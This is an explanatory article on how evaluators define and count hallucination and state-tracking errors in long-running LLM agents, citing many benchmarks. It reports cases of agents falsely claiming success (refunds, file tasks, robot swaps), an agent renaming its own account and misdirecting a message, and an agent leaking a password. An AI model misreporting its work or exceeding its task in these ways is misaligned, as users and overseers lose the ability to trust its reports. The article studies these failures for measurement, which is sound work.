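# Measuring state tracking and hallucination rates in long-horizon LLM agent evaluations

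## What happens in a long agent run and what evaluators record

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. Companies use agents to write software, research questions on the web and answer customers, and one job can take hundreds of steps. Two kinds of error matter especially on long jobs. The agent can lose track of the situation, for example by trying to edit a file it has already deleted. It can also assert or act on something without grounds, which researchers broadly call hallucination. Evaluators count both kinds of error and publish the result as a rate. The meaning of that rate depends on what happened during the runs and what the evaluators recorded.

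### One task from instruction to final report

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) use the simple task of finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 as an example. They say it takes at least eight actions, starting with a search, a price filter and a sort by rating, and ending at the checkout. The table below fills in the rest with plausible actions and assumes the buyer also asked for a new pair rather than a refurbished one.

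| Step | Action | Observed result | What the agent now has to keep in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for wireless headphones | A page of products | Budget of $200; new items only |
| 2 | Filter by price | A shorter page | The price filter is on |
| 3 | Sort by rating | The same products, reordered | The best-rated product is at the top |
| 4 | Open the top product | A product page | Its price and condition |
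| 5 | Select the "new" version | The price changes to $180 | Still within budget |
| 6 | Add it to the cart | The cart holds one item | No need to add it again |
| 7 | Enter the delivery address | The shop accepts the address | Only payment remains |
| 8 | Check out | An order number | The purchase is complete |

Each row is one step, a cycle of model output, action and observed result. The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions. When the model writes a request to apply the price filter, the harness applies it and adds the new page to the text the model reads before its next step. The harness also stores notes and removes parts of the history when it exceeds the amount of text the model can read at once.

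The harness can itself cause failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model provider crashed the directing agent. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. An evaluator who read only the final answers could easily have blamed the model for inventing them.

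Many researchers therefore use the word "agent" for the model and harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* does so, as does *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from several agent benchmarks. The harness can make a large difference to the score. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. It scored 95% after researchers fixed faults in the grading and the tasks and moved the model to a less restrictive harness. Because the fixes and the new harness were introduced together, their separate effects are unknown, but an error rate still describes a model in a particular harness.

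The last column of the table describes the state, meaning the facts about the task and its environment that matter for the next action. An agent makes a state-tracking error when it acts on a state that differs from the one its observations so far would establish. In an online shopping example from Wang, Bai and colleagues, an agent filters for new items, navigates for a long time and then puts a "renewed" item in the cart, although the requirement for a new item was still in the text available to the model.

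A run is one complete attempt at a task, and a transcript is the record of every step in it. Other authors call a run a trial, rollout or episode, and a transcript a trace, trajectory or log. The transcript includes the agent's final report to its user, which may be wrong. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

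Some runs also have a supervisor, a person or a second model that reviews the agent's plan before the agent carries it out. In the "plan mode" of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, for example, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan. In most configurations, it cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan. The user can accept the plan, edit its text or send it back with comments. A user who accepts it also chooses whether to review each later edit or let the agent proceed in "auto mode", where a second model checks its actions. Two runs with approved plans can therefore be supervised quite differently.

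### What "long" means

Nobody would call eight steps long. For longer runs evaluators have several measures, and these often disagree.

The most direct way to measure the length of a run is to count its steps. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) does this and notes that harnesses limit the number of steps, with the coding agent RepairAgent stopping after 40 iterations and OpenHands allowed up to 100. But step counts are hard to compare across harnesses. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that another coding agent, SWE-agent, usually took two to three times as many steps as OpenHands.

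Length can also be measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In *UltraHorizon*, a benchmark by Luo, Zhang and colleagues in which agents have to discover hidden rules, runs average more than 35,000 tokens and 60 tool calls in the standard setting, and more than 200,000 tokens and 400 tool calls in the heaviest. Token counts are a poor measure of difficulty. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that runs of a simulated vending business can exceed 20 million tokens although the individual decisions are simple. Other evaluations set a time limit instead, of up to eight hours.

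*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the independent evaluator METR, sorts tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. METR stresses that this measures the task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions, so a "two-hour task" may produce a short transcript.

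The most important feature of a task for studying state tracking is whether its later steps depend on earlier ones. Wang, Wen and colleagues therefore reserve the term "long-horizon" for tasks in which success depends on the agent remembering the state, respecting the links between steps or recovering when something goes wrong over many interactions. METR similarly treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent could do them all while rarely needing to remember anything from one problem to the next.

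### Required length and realised length

A long transcript may also come from a short task. Wang, Bai and colleagues define a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions an optimal strategy needs to complete it. The headphone purchase has an intrinsic horizon of eight. If an agent spends 50 actions failing at one part of it, the realised length is at least 50, but the required length is still eight. Many computer tasks are short in this sense. Epoch AI, describing an analysis of the desktop benchmark OSWorld, reports that most of its tasks need fewer than ten clicks, text entries or keyboard commands, though a few need dozens or hundreds.

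Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. In the training data for *ReCast* (2026), 1,496 failed runs averaged 25.9 steps and 1,044 successful ones averaged 17.2. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer for two coding agents on two benchmarks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) studied 19 coding agents and found that each took more steps when it failed than when it succeeded. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the agents that succeeded took about 10% more steps than those that failed. Harder tasks lead to longer runs whatever the result, which explains part of the link between length and failure. A run of 150 steps could therefore be a thorough solution to a hard task or a failed attempt at an easy one.

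Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a case of the latter from a benchmark that simulates a software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. Instead, it renamed its own administrator account to "Alex Turner" and later sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for Alex's reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes and 98 agent actions, the agent had not copied the repository. Only the renaming and the misdirected message had changed anything in the company's systems.

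### From transcript to published rate

Somebody has to turn transcripts like this one into a number, and the number depends on five decisions.

Evaluators start by defining the error. Researchers use competing definitions of hallucination, and even a simpler category, such as refusal, needs a cut-off. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives an example scale with four grades, from an agent that earnestly tries to solve the task to one that persistently refuses and never attempts it. The middle two grades cover partial and indirect refusal, and a published refusal rate depends on whether evaluators count these as refusals.

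Evaluators can then detect errors by reading the transcripts or by using a model as a judge. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), outlines a process in which evaluators prepare the logs, design an automated scanner and validate it, repeating the last two stages as needed. What a judge can detect depends largely on the material it receives. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of 800 runs averaging 92.3 steps, one kind of judge received only the transcript and another received a full package of evidence. A judge with only the transcript would have trouble catching the flight-booking agent's error, because the evidence that the reservation is missing is in the database.

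The third decision is what to divide the error count by. Suppose a reader marks one error in the run with the renamed account, the false belief that Alex Turner had received the question. One error in 98 actions is about 1% per step, a rate this low only because the agent spent 81 of those actions waiting. If the harness had stopped the run when the waiting began, the rate would have been one error in 17 actions, or about 6%. A reader who marks all 81 waiting turns as errors gets 83%. If evaluators instead count the share of runs that contain an error, the figure for this single run is 100%.

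Evaluators also choose the tasks and the number of runs for each. METR launches six independent runs per task, whereas the new data in *Messier* come from one run for each agent and task. Wang, Wen and colleagues recommend counting every attempted task, including those that ended in a timeout or a request for help. They also advise treating each task as a cluster when estimating uncertainty, because the steps within a task are related, and a thousand steps from ten tasks therefore carry much less information than a thousand independent observations.

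Evaluators who publish a rate also need to report who could intervene in the run, at what point, and what they did. Otherwise, readers cannot tell how many errors the agent avoided and how many a person caught. Wang, Wen and colleagues propose a minimal record that includes the limits of human involvement, along with the model, prompts, tools, memory, budget, realised length and how each run ended.

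### Benchmarks and case studies

Evaluators apply this procedure in two different settings. One is the benchmark, a set of many tasks that are scored automatically. For example, SWE-bench Verified gives agents real software problems from public code repositories, and a solution passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others. Automatic scoring scales well, and METR's procedure produces about 1,000 runs for each model. But the tests measure only the outcome. If an agent invents a fact at step 30 and corrects it at step 40, evaluators will find the error only by reading the transcript.

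In a case study, evaluators give an agent one task or a few and read the transcripts closely. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) survey such work in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* and have begun a regular series called CRUX. They place evaluations on a gradient, from single questions through agent benchmarks to long tasks in real settings. The long tasks differ from an ordinary benchmark in five dimensions: use of live services, duration, number of tasks, permission for people to intervene, and reliance on close reading rather than an aggregate score. Case studies include few tasks partly because of cost. One experiment, in which agents built a C compiler, cost about $20,000, and few evaluators could afford to repeat that hundreds of times.

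Close reading of transcripts finds things that automatic scoring misses, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that transcripts can run to hundreds of millions of tokens and that no pass through them is certain to find every error. They also note that chance variation between runs can exceed the difference between two agents. A case study can therefore show that an error happens and how it came about, but it is poorly suited to showing how often it happens. An evaluation with twenty or thirty tasks and human readers has features of both a case study and an automatically scored evaluation.

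### An invented report

The following report is invented as a test case for the methods in later sections. An evaluation team gave an agent thirty long tasks. The agent wrote one plan for each task, and a supervisor approved twenty of them. The agent then carried out each approved plan once, in a run of about 150 steps. Readers of the transcripts found no hallucinations, but they found two runs in which the agent lost track of state.

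The invented team could publish its second finding as 10% of runs, as 6.7% of tasks or, if each of the two runs contained a single error, as less than 0.1% of roughly 3,000 steps. The report also leaves a good deal open:

- What did the readers count as a hallucination, and would an invented value in a tool call have qualified as well as a false sentence in the final report?
- How did they establish that the agent had lost track of state, and could it have done so in other runs without any visible sign?
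- Were the readers people or models, what evidence did they have besides the transcripts, and how many errors did they miss?
- Did the tasks require about 150 steps, or did a limit in the harness or the agent's own mistakes produce that figure?
- When did the two runs go wrong, and did the agent recover in either of them?
- How high could the true hallucination rate be when twenty single runs show none?
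- How did the team choose the thirty tasks, and which other tasks do they represent?
- Why did the supervisor turn down ten plans, did the supervisor edit any of the other twenty, and did anyone intervene after the runs began?

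## Defining hallucination so that it can be counted

The readers in the invented report found no hallucinations in twenty runs, but that result depends on what they counted as a hallucination. Researchers disagree about what to check an output against. Some compare it with the information the agent had at the time, others with a cited source or the correct answer. The same sentence can pass one of these checks and fail another.

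### What researchers compare the output with

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an action as a hallucination if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run or what the agent currently observes. For example, an agent might exceed the user's request, redo a step it has already completed or click a button that does not exist. If an agent opens the wrong menu because it does not know the software, the mistake does not count as a hallucination, since the agent has not made anything up.

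One of their cases comes from a simulated software company. An agent asked the chief technology officer, played by a language model, to approve taking code repositories offline for a security audit. The officer asked how long the repositories would be unavailable. The agent answered that the inspection should take "about 1-2 weeks", an estimate with no basis in its instructions or observations. A faithful agent would have said it did not know, or asked its user.

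Such moments are hard to reproduce, because two runs of the same task soon diverge. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran agents in six existing test environments and looked for steps where the agent faced a known trap and had enough information to avoid it. They saved everything the agent would read at each of these steps and used another model to write variations. Each model under test then produced a single next action, which a judge model scored as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. The eleven models that completed the evaluation, all from 2024 and 2025, hallucinated at 29% to 44% of these decision points. The rate depended heavily on the trap, ranging from 41% to 65% when the user's goal was impossible but from 0% to 15% when the trap was a pop-up.

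*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) also checks the agent against its transcript, but divides the errors more finely. The paper tests nine models on 224 tasks in copies of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar, and uses a judge model to label the errors in 3,955 runs. The judge's instructions separate inventing from forgetting and guessing. If an agent sees that a meeting has moved and later acts on the old time, it has made a state-tracking error. If it assumes that the meeting lasts an hour without checking, it has made an assumption error. It hallucinates state only if it asserts something invented, such as a meeting that never existed. The judge also looks for invented actions, invented tool capabilities and false claims that the task is complete.

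By this definition, 36.8% of runs contained a hallucination, ranging from 12.3% to 61.7% across models. The figure excludes invented parameters, such as a made-up ID in a tool call, which Pysklo and colleagues group with other parameter errors. Parameter errors occurred in 43.3% of runs, but some involved no invention, and some occurred in runs already counted as containing a hallucination. The share of runs with any hallucination, including invented parameters, could therefore be anywhere from 36.8% to about 80%. The distinction is also hard to apply, because the paper's own example of a hallucination involves an invented parameter. In that run, Gemini 3 Flash opened a Slack conversation, received its ID and then used a different ID that it had made up.

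A third approach is to check claims against outside sources. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested chat models rather than agents, using questions about law, research, medicine and programming. Each conversation had an opening question and two follow-ups, and the models had to cite sources for their factual claims. For the first three subjects, a judge model searched the web to check whether each cited source existed and whether its text supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. For programming, where citations are rare, the judge looked for packages, functions and arguments that do not exist.

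The lowest average hallucination rate was 30.2%, for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. Without search, the same model reached 60.0%, and the small model GPT-5-nano reached 85.1%. On research questions, Opus 4.5 with search cited a wrong or nonexistent source in 7.0% of claims, but the source did not support the content in 29.5%, so an evaluator who checked only that the references were real would have missed most of the errors.

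*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a run as hallucinated if its final answer is plausible but wrong. It then identifies the step that caused the error. Let *y* be the run's answer, *y\** the correct answer, and *y*(*t*) the answer the run would have given if step *t* had been corrected and the agent had continued from there. The responsible step is the smallest *t* for which *y* ≠ *y\** and *y*(*t*) = *y\**. In one example, an agent mislabels three regions in its first step, passes the wrong labels to a Python program and reports a wrong result. Correcting the program's inputs might also have corrected the answer, but the rule selects step 1 because it came first.

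Human annotators traced the errors back by reading the transcripts, with the help of model-written solutions. They initially agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run was hallucinated, but only 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible. Of the 693 runs in the dataset, 443 (64%) were hallucinated. This is a poor estimate of how often agents hallucinate, because Liu and colleagues selected the runs to be difficult. They removed runs that ended without an answer, runs with fewer than three valid steps, and runs that four judge models all labelled the same way. The remaining runs averaged only 7.6 steps.

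| Study | What counts as an error | What the count is divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | An action unfaithful to instructions, history or observations | Saved decision points chosen for their risk | 29–44% |
| Pysklo and colleagues | An invented state, action, outcome, capability or piece of context | Runs | 12–62% |
| Fan and colleagues | A claim whose source does not exist or does not support it; invented code elements | Claims, or whole responses for programming | 30–85% |
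| Liu and colleagues | A plausible but wrong final answer | Runs selected for difficulty | 64% |

The percentages in the last column are not a sound basis for ranking these studies' models or tasks, because the researchers counted different things, divided by different totals and chose their material in different ways.

### Hard cases

The definitions differ most clearly in cases where truth, evidence and outcome do not agree. The headphone purchase from the previous section can provide several examples.

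An agent may report something that was true earlier but no longer is. Suppose it sees a price of $180, and the shop raises the price to $205 before checkout. If no later page showed the new price, the agent's report that it paid $180 is false but matches everything it observed, so Zhang and colleagues' definition would not count it as a hallucination. If the checkout page did show $205, the same report contradicts an observation, and their definition would count it. Pysklo and colleagues would more likely treat this second case as forgetting, and so as a state-tracking error. The report reads the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs the transcript to tell them apart.

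A similar problem arises when a model's training data is outdated. Fan and colleagues exclude this case from their definition of hallucination because they consider it a separate failure from making a claim without support. The distinction is sensible for diagnosing models, but it doesn't help a user who acts on an outdated claim.

Suppose the agent tells its user that the headphones will arrive on Tuesday without looking up the delivery date, and they do arrive that day. Liu and colleagues would find no error if that were the final answer, because it is correct. Fan and colleagues' judge would reject even a true claim if the cited source did not support it. Pysklo and colleagues use one label for guessing a value without checking and another for asserting an invented value as fact, and a confident guess fits both.

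An evaluation of reliability should count lucky guesses, since the same habit of guessing will produce false dates on other orders. Lucky guesses may also be common among runs that pass. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes work by Cao and colleagues on a customer-service benchmark, where 27% to 78% of recorded successes contained procedural violations. These included skipped policy checks, fabricated communications, and wrong procedures that happened to produce the right result.

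Definitions of hallucination differ in how they treat an invented value that the agent later corrects. When Gemini 3 Flash used its made-up conversation ID, Slack returned an error because the channel did not exist. Suppose the agent had then returned to the real ID and finished the task. Under a definition based on the final answer, this would not count as a hallucination. It would count under Zhang and colleagues' test, which stops after a single action and gives the agent no chance to recover. Pysklo and colleagues mark the error as present and separately report how often runs recover from each type of error. Their approach is the most informative of the three for long runs because it distinguishes an agent that often invents values and corrects them from one that never invents any, even if both finish their tasks.

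Some errors, however, cannot be undone even if the agent notices them one step later. In another case from Zhang and colleagues, an agent wrongly assumed it had switched to a colleague's chat window and sent that colleague's password to somebody else.

None of the four definitions requires the evaluator to establish whether an agent had the truth available when it reported something false. Suppose an agent writes in its reasoning that the software tests did not run, then says in its final report that they passed. Under Pysklo and colleagues' scheme, the report would count as a hallucination because it conflicts with the transcript, and so would a false report that came from honest confusion. Their judge also has a label for reasoning that contradicts the action that follows, but that label is grouped with the reasoning errors and covers much more than deception.

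Evaluators have good reason to keep such cases separate. Better notes or documentation may help an agent that has lost track of the tests, but they will do little for one that recorded the result correctly but misreports it. The agent's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what produced the output, but without it the two cases can look identical.

### False reports of success

An agent's false report of success is an especially harmful form of hallucination because the user has no reason to check it. Pysklo and colleagues print one such run in full. The user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to create a "hub", a type of shared collection in the file-storage service Box, and add eight files to it. Without documentation for the hub feature, the model tried a different feature and received an empty response. It then reported that it had created the hub, added the files and verified the result, though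 it had done none of these things. With the documentation, the same model completed the task.

Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, compared believed and actual success directly. They had language models control a simulated robot in a two-room household. The robot first had to place three objects on a shelf, and then swap a mug and a cube. It could hold only one object at a time, so the swap required a temporary resting place. The model ended each task by reporting a status of success or failure. The researchers treated this status as the model's belief and checked it against the simulator's record of where the objects were.

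DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial. It completed all 311 shelf tasks but only 75.5% of its 306 swaps, so about 75 of its reports were false. These false reports make up 100% of its failures, 24.5% of its swaps and 12% of all its runs. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also falsely reported success, but they acknowledged some of their failures. Claude 4 Sonnet made no false reports of success, but it succeeded in all 34 of its runs, so the trials don't show how it would have described a failure.

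The study is limited as evidence about these models in general, because the objects started in the same places every time and the researchers ran DeepSeek in a heavily compressed form that may have weakened it. But it also illustrates how a false report can affect later tasks. The robot stored its task reports in a memory that it could search during later tasks, and each report included the model's own judgment of whether it had succeeded. A failed swap could therefore be stored as a successful example. Shaji and colleagues suspect that this is why more memories did not reliably improve performance.

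False success is also common in customer service. Advani examined 9,876 public runs in which models from eight families handled simulated requests about flights, shopping and phone service. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended with the agent claiming to have completed an action, such as a refund, that had not taken place. That is 35.6% of failures and 6.2% of all runs. A company needs the first figure to judge whether it can rely on agents to report their failures. The second figure is the share of all customers who would receive a false confirmation. The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

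The figure is much higher in a second set of runs, from AppWorld, a benchmark of personal apps. The agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes, and it wrote "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs with an informative status. Advani excluded two agent designs that always write "success" on completion, since their status isn't evidence of what the model would have reported, and 3,120 runs that stopped without writing any status. Both exclusions are reasonable for studying how agents assess themselves, but a user of one of the excluded designs would still be told "success" after a failed run.

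### What to divide by

The rate for a single run depends on the denominator, as with the renamed account in the previous section. For hallucinations, evaluators can also divide by the number of claims. Suppose an agent makes 40 checkable claims in a 100-step run. Four claims, all within the same two steps, have no support, but the final answer is right.

| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Hallucination rate |
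|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims among all checkable claims | 4 / 40 | 10% |
| Steps with an unsupported claim among all steps | 2 / 100 | 2% |
| Runs with an unsupported claim among all runs | 1 / 1 | 100% |
| Runs with a wrong final answer among all runs | 0 / 1 | 0% |

The claim rate is most useful to someone deciding how far to trust a sentence in the agent's report. The step rate helps a developer decide how often to interrupt the agent for a check. The run rate suits tasks where any fabrication is unacceptable, such as preparing a legal filing. The final-answer rate is enough only if nobody will read or rely on anything else the agent produced.

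Rates with different denominators should not be averaged together, but Fan and colleagues do so in their headline figures. For Opus 4.5 with search, the rates they average are 33.0% of legal claims, 29.6% of research claims, 29.2% of medical claims and 29.0% of programming responses. A programming response counts as a hallucination if it contains one invented function, even if the rest of the code is correct. The 30.2% average is therefore not a share of claims or of responses. The four rates are close together for this model, so averaging them matters less than it does for other models.

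An agent can also avoid an unsupported claim by saying that it does not know. Suppose a more cautious agent, in the same position as the one in the invented run, makes only 20 of the 40 claims, and two of them are unsupported. Its hallucination rate is still 10%, although it made half as many errors. If the evaluator divides by all 40 opportunities to make a claim, the rate is 5%. But by that measure, an agent that always abstained would score 0% while being useless, so the evaluator has to report the abstention rate alongside the hallucination rate.

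Conversely, an agent can lower its hallucination rate by saying more. If the original agent added 60 trivial and true claims, its rate would fall from 10% to 4%, even though it still made the same four hallucinated claims. Fan and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling at most five claims from each response, but the number of claims still varied. On legal questions, Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 46.2% of 1,184 claims at its lowest reasoning setting and in 44.8% of 1,454 claims at its highest. The rate fell slightly, but the number of hallucinated claims rose from about 547 to about 651.

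The choice of questions also affects how often models abstain. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure. Models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and gave more wrong answers when it was obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that models have seen just enough about an obscure item to attempt an answer. A test mostly about invented items could therefore make a model look more careful than it would be in ordinary use.

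Some tasks contain many situations that tempt an agent to invent something, and others contain almost none. Zhang and colleagues calculated their hallucination rates of 29% to 44% using only decision points that contain such a trap, so these figures cannot serve as rates per ordinary step. If traps occur in 5 of every 100 steps, and an agent hallucinates at 30% of them and nowhere else, its rate is 1.5 hallucinations per 100 steps. On tasks with no traps, the same agent would have a rate of zero.

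The harness can also remove chances to err. When Pysklo and colleagues added the relevant documentation to the prompt, the share of runs with a hallucination fell by 21.2 percentage points. The models and tasks were the same, but the agents had less missing information to fill in. Reports of hallucination rates should therefore describe what the agent had to find out for itself.

### Broad and narrow definitions

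A broad definition makes evaluators less likely to miss errors that matter. Liu and colleagues' definition covers every plausible wrong answer, including those caused by bad arithmetic or a missing tool call, and their annotators had little trouble agreeing on it. But a rate defined this way is close to an ordinary failure rate. A developer who learns that 20% of runs are hallucinated cannot tell whether the agent needs a calculator, better search results or training to admit ignorance. The definition also misses every fabrication that leaves the final answer correct.

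A narrow definition makes the cause clearer and the count easier to defend. Few would dispute, for example, that citing a nonexistent court case is a hallucination. But a low rate can be badly misleading, as when Opus 4.5 cited real sources that did not support its claims. Narrow definitions also require evaluators to distinguish between similar errors. To separate forgetting from inventing, a judge has to work out from the transcript why the agent acted as it did, and an agent that ignores an earlier observation often leaves no explanation. Tests built specifically for state tracking can help because the evaluator controls what the agent has seen.

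The best compromise is to label errors narrowly and publish both the separate counts and a combined one, because readers can't recover the narrow categories from a single broad total. Readers who prefer a broader definition can add the categories together, provided that the evaluator also reports how many runs contain more than one type of error.

The invented report gives no such breakdown. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, an action that contradicts the agent's earlier observations is a hallucination. If the agent took such an action in each of the two runs where it lost track of state, the hallucination rate rises from zero to 10% of runs, even though the transcripts are the same. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the count depends on whether the twenty final answers were correct, which the report omits.

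## Testing whether an agent keeps track of state

In the invented report, readers of the transcripts found two runs in which the agent lost track of state. A transcript shows what the agent saw, wrote and did, but not directly what it took to be true, so readers usually have to infer a state-tracking error from an action that makes no sense given the earlier observations. Researchers have built several tests to detect these errors more systematically.

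### True state, observation and belief state

The tests are based on a model of decision-making called a partially observable Markov decision process. At each moment, the environment has a true state. The agent takes an action, which may change the state, and receives an observation that may reveal only part of the result. In the headphone purchase, the true state includes the shop's current price, its stock and the contents of the cart, while the observation is the page that the harness passes to the model. "Markov" means that the true state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. At checkout, for example, it no longer matters whether the agent sorted the products before or after filtering them.

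An agent may never see the whole true state, so it has to work from a belief state, which summarises what its instructions, actions and observations imply about it. Formally, a belief state assigns a probability to every possible true state. Some tests use a simpler version, the set of states that the evidence has not ruled out. Evaluators calculate the correct belief state from the evidence and compare it with the one that the agent's answers or actions imply.

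An agent's belief state can be consistent with everything the agent has observed and still be wrong about the world. For example, the shop might raise the price of the headphones without showing the agent a new page. An evaluator who compared the agent's belief with the shop's database would then wrongly record a state-tracking error.

This problem does not arise in ListWorld, a game that Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) created for *LUMINA*, because the agent always has enough information to work out the true state. The agent receives a starting list and a shorter target list, and must remove the extra items one at a time by position, working from left to right. The game does not show it the updated list. Suppose the agent has to reduce [a, b, c, d, e] to [a, c, e], with positions counted from zero, as in Python.

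| Moment | Actual list, with positions | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a (0), b (1), c (2), d (3), e (4) | Remove position 1, which is b |
| After the first removal | a (0), c (1), d (2), e (3) | Remove position 2, which is d |
| After the second removal | a (0), c (1), e (2) | Declare the task done |

When the agent removes b, every later item moves down one position. If the agent still relies on the original positions, it will try to remove d by removing the item at position 3, which is now e. The list becomes [a, c, d], and no action can bring e back. The agent would probably then declare success, because according to the original positions it has removed b and d. The left-to-right rule makes this a test of state tracking. Without it, the agent could remove d first and then b, and both original positions would still be correct.

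### Tracking, recalling and choosing

An agent might delete e by mistake for any of three reasons, and the deletion looks the same in each case. It may have forgotten that e was in the target, which is a failure of recall. It may have lost track of the current list, which is a failure of state tracking. State tracking is the step between recall and choice, in which the agent combines what it was told with everything that has changed since. Or the agent may know both lists and still choose the wrong item.

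Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tried to separate tracking from recall in *HORIZONBENCH*. They generated six-month chat histories for 360 simulated users, averaging about 4,300 turns each, in which life events change the users' preferences. In one history, a restaurant owner seeking emotional support at first prefers stories and imagery. She later announces a run for city council, and the simulator changes her preference to step-by-step action plans. The model under test reads the history and chooses which of five replies suits her now. One wrong reply matches her old preference, so a model that picks it may have recalled that preference without updating it.

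The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When models got a changed preference wrong, they picked the outdated reply more than a third of the time, compared with the 25% expected from choosing among the wrong replies at random.

The results do not fully support Li and colleagues' conclusion that state tracking is the main bottleneck. The average gap between changed and unchanged preferences was only 2.7 percentage points, so models did almost as badly when they had nothing to update. The users also never state their new preferences, so models have to infer them, and running for office does not logically imply a taste for action plans. The majority answers of human annotators were right on only 56% to 64% of the questions. Some of the models' errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous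 evidence.

### Asking for the believed state

A more direct way to test state tracking is to have the model list what is still possible given the evidence so far, and check the answer. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called BeliefTrack. In one of its two tasks, a hidden rule determines which sets of three numbers are acceptable. The model receives labelled examples and, at each turn, lists the rules that are still possible. In the other, it receives measurements from an electrical circuit and lists the possible faults. Both tasks have a limited number of candidates, so a program can calculate the correct list at every turn.

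The following conversation is made up, but it uses three of the benchmark's candidate rules: the numbers are in ascending order, they add up to more than 10, or the largest is at most 5 more than the smallest.

| Turn | New information | Rules still possible | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 8, 1 is not acceptable | Ascending; difference of at most 5 | |
| 2 | −1, 7, 8 is acceptable | Ascending | |
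| 3 | 4, 5, 6 is acceptable | Ascending | Stay |
| 4 | Correction: −1, 7, 8 is not acceptable | Difference of at most 5 | Update |
| 5 | "A professor is sure the rule is ascending" | Difference of at most 5 | Isolate |

The first example rules out "more than 10", because 3, 8 and 1 add up to 12. The third example changes nothing, so a model that changes its answer there has failed to stay. The correction in turn 4 is harder, because the model has to drop the rule it had settled on and bring back one it had eliminated. If it does not, it has failed to update. The professor's remark is not evidence under the rules of the task. Xu and colleagues test whether a model ignores such remarks by running the same conversation with and without them. A model fails to isolate if it answers correctly only when the remark is absent.

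The main experiments used two small models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed on 97% to 99% of items in every category. The newer Qwen3.5-9B had failure rates on rule and circuit items, respectively, of 47.0% and 43.2% for staying, 60.0% and 62.7% for updating, and 83.7% and 95.4% for isolating. Appeals to authority hurt performance more than flattery or time pressure.

Xu and colleagues ran each item three times and counted it as failed if any run failed, so these percentages are higher than the failure rates for single runs. If 47.0% of items failed, the share of individual runs that failed could be from 16% to 47%. Larger models also did better. In a pilot with 135 rule items that contained irrelevant remarks, the error rate was 46.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 31.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 20.0% for GPT-5.2.

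Telling the model how to track its beliefs did not reliably help. Instructions to list valid evidence and recheck every candidate reduced some failure rates, but they raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate of failing to update on rule items from 60.0% to 69.0%. Training worked much better, and this rate fell to 8.0% when Xu and colleagues rewarded the model for correct lists on the rule task. The rate on the circuit task, which was not used in this training, also fell, from 62.7% to 21.4%, so the model had learned more than how to handle number rules.

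Asking a model about the current state may prompt it to remember that state. BeliefTrack tells the model to write out its beliefs, whereas an agent editing files may go fifty steps without anyone asking which files still exist. The agent's failure rate could therefore be higher than a test with regular questions would suggest. The instructions experiment does not show whether asking has this effect, because the models had to state their beliefs with or without the extra instructions.

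A stated belief can also differ from the information that guides the model's actions. Xu and colleagues cut conversations off at various turns and asked the model to rank all the candidates. Sometimes it ranked a correct candidate first after leaving it out of its list of possible rules or faults. Similarly, an agent might describe the state correctly when asked and then act on an older version. BeliefTrack also requires some logic and arithmetic, so a model that adds 3, 8 and 1 incorrectly may appear to have lost track of the evidence.

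### Comparing the final state

Evaluators can also check the files or database an agent leaves behind instead of what it says. This is difficult for long editing jobs, because someone would have to prepare the correct version of every document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoid this problem by using edits that the model can reverse. Their Microsoft Research benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, from Python code to recipes and music notation.

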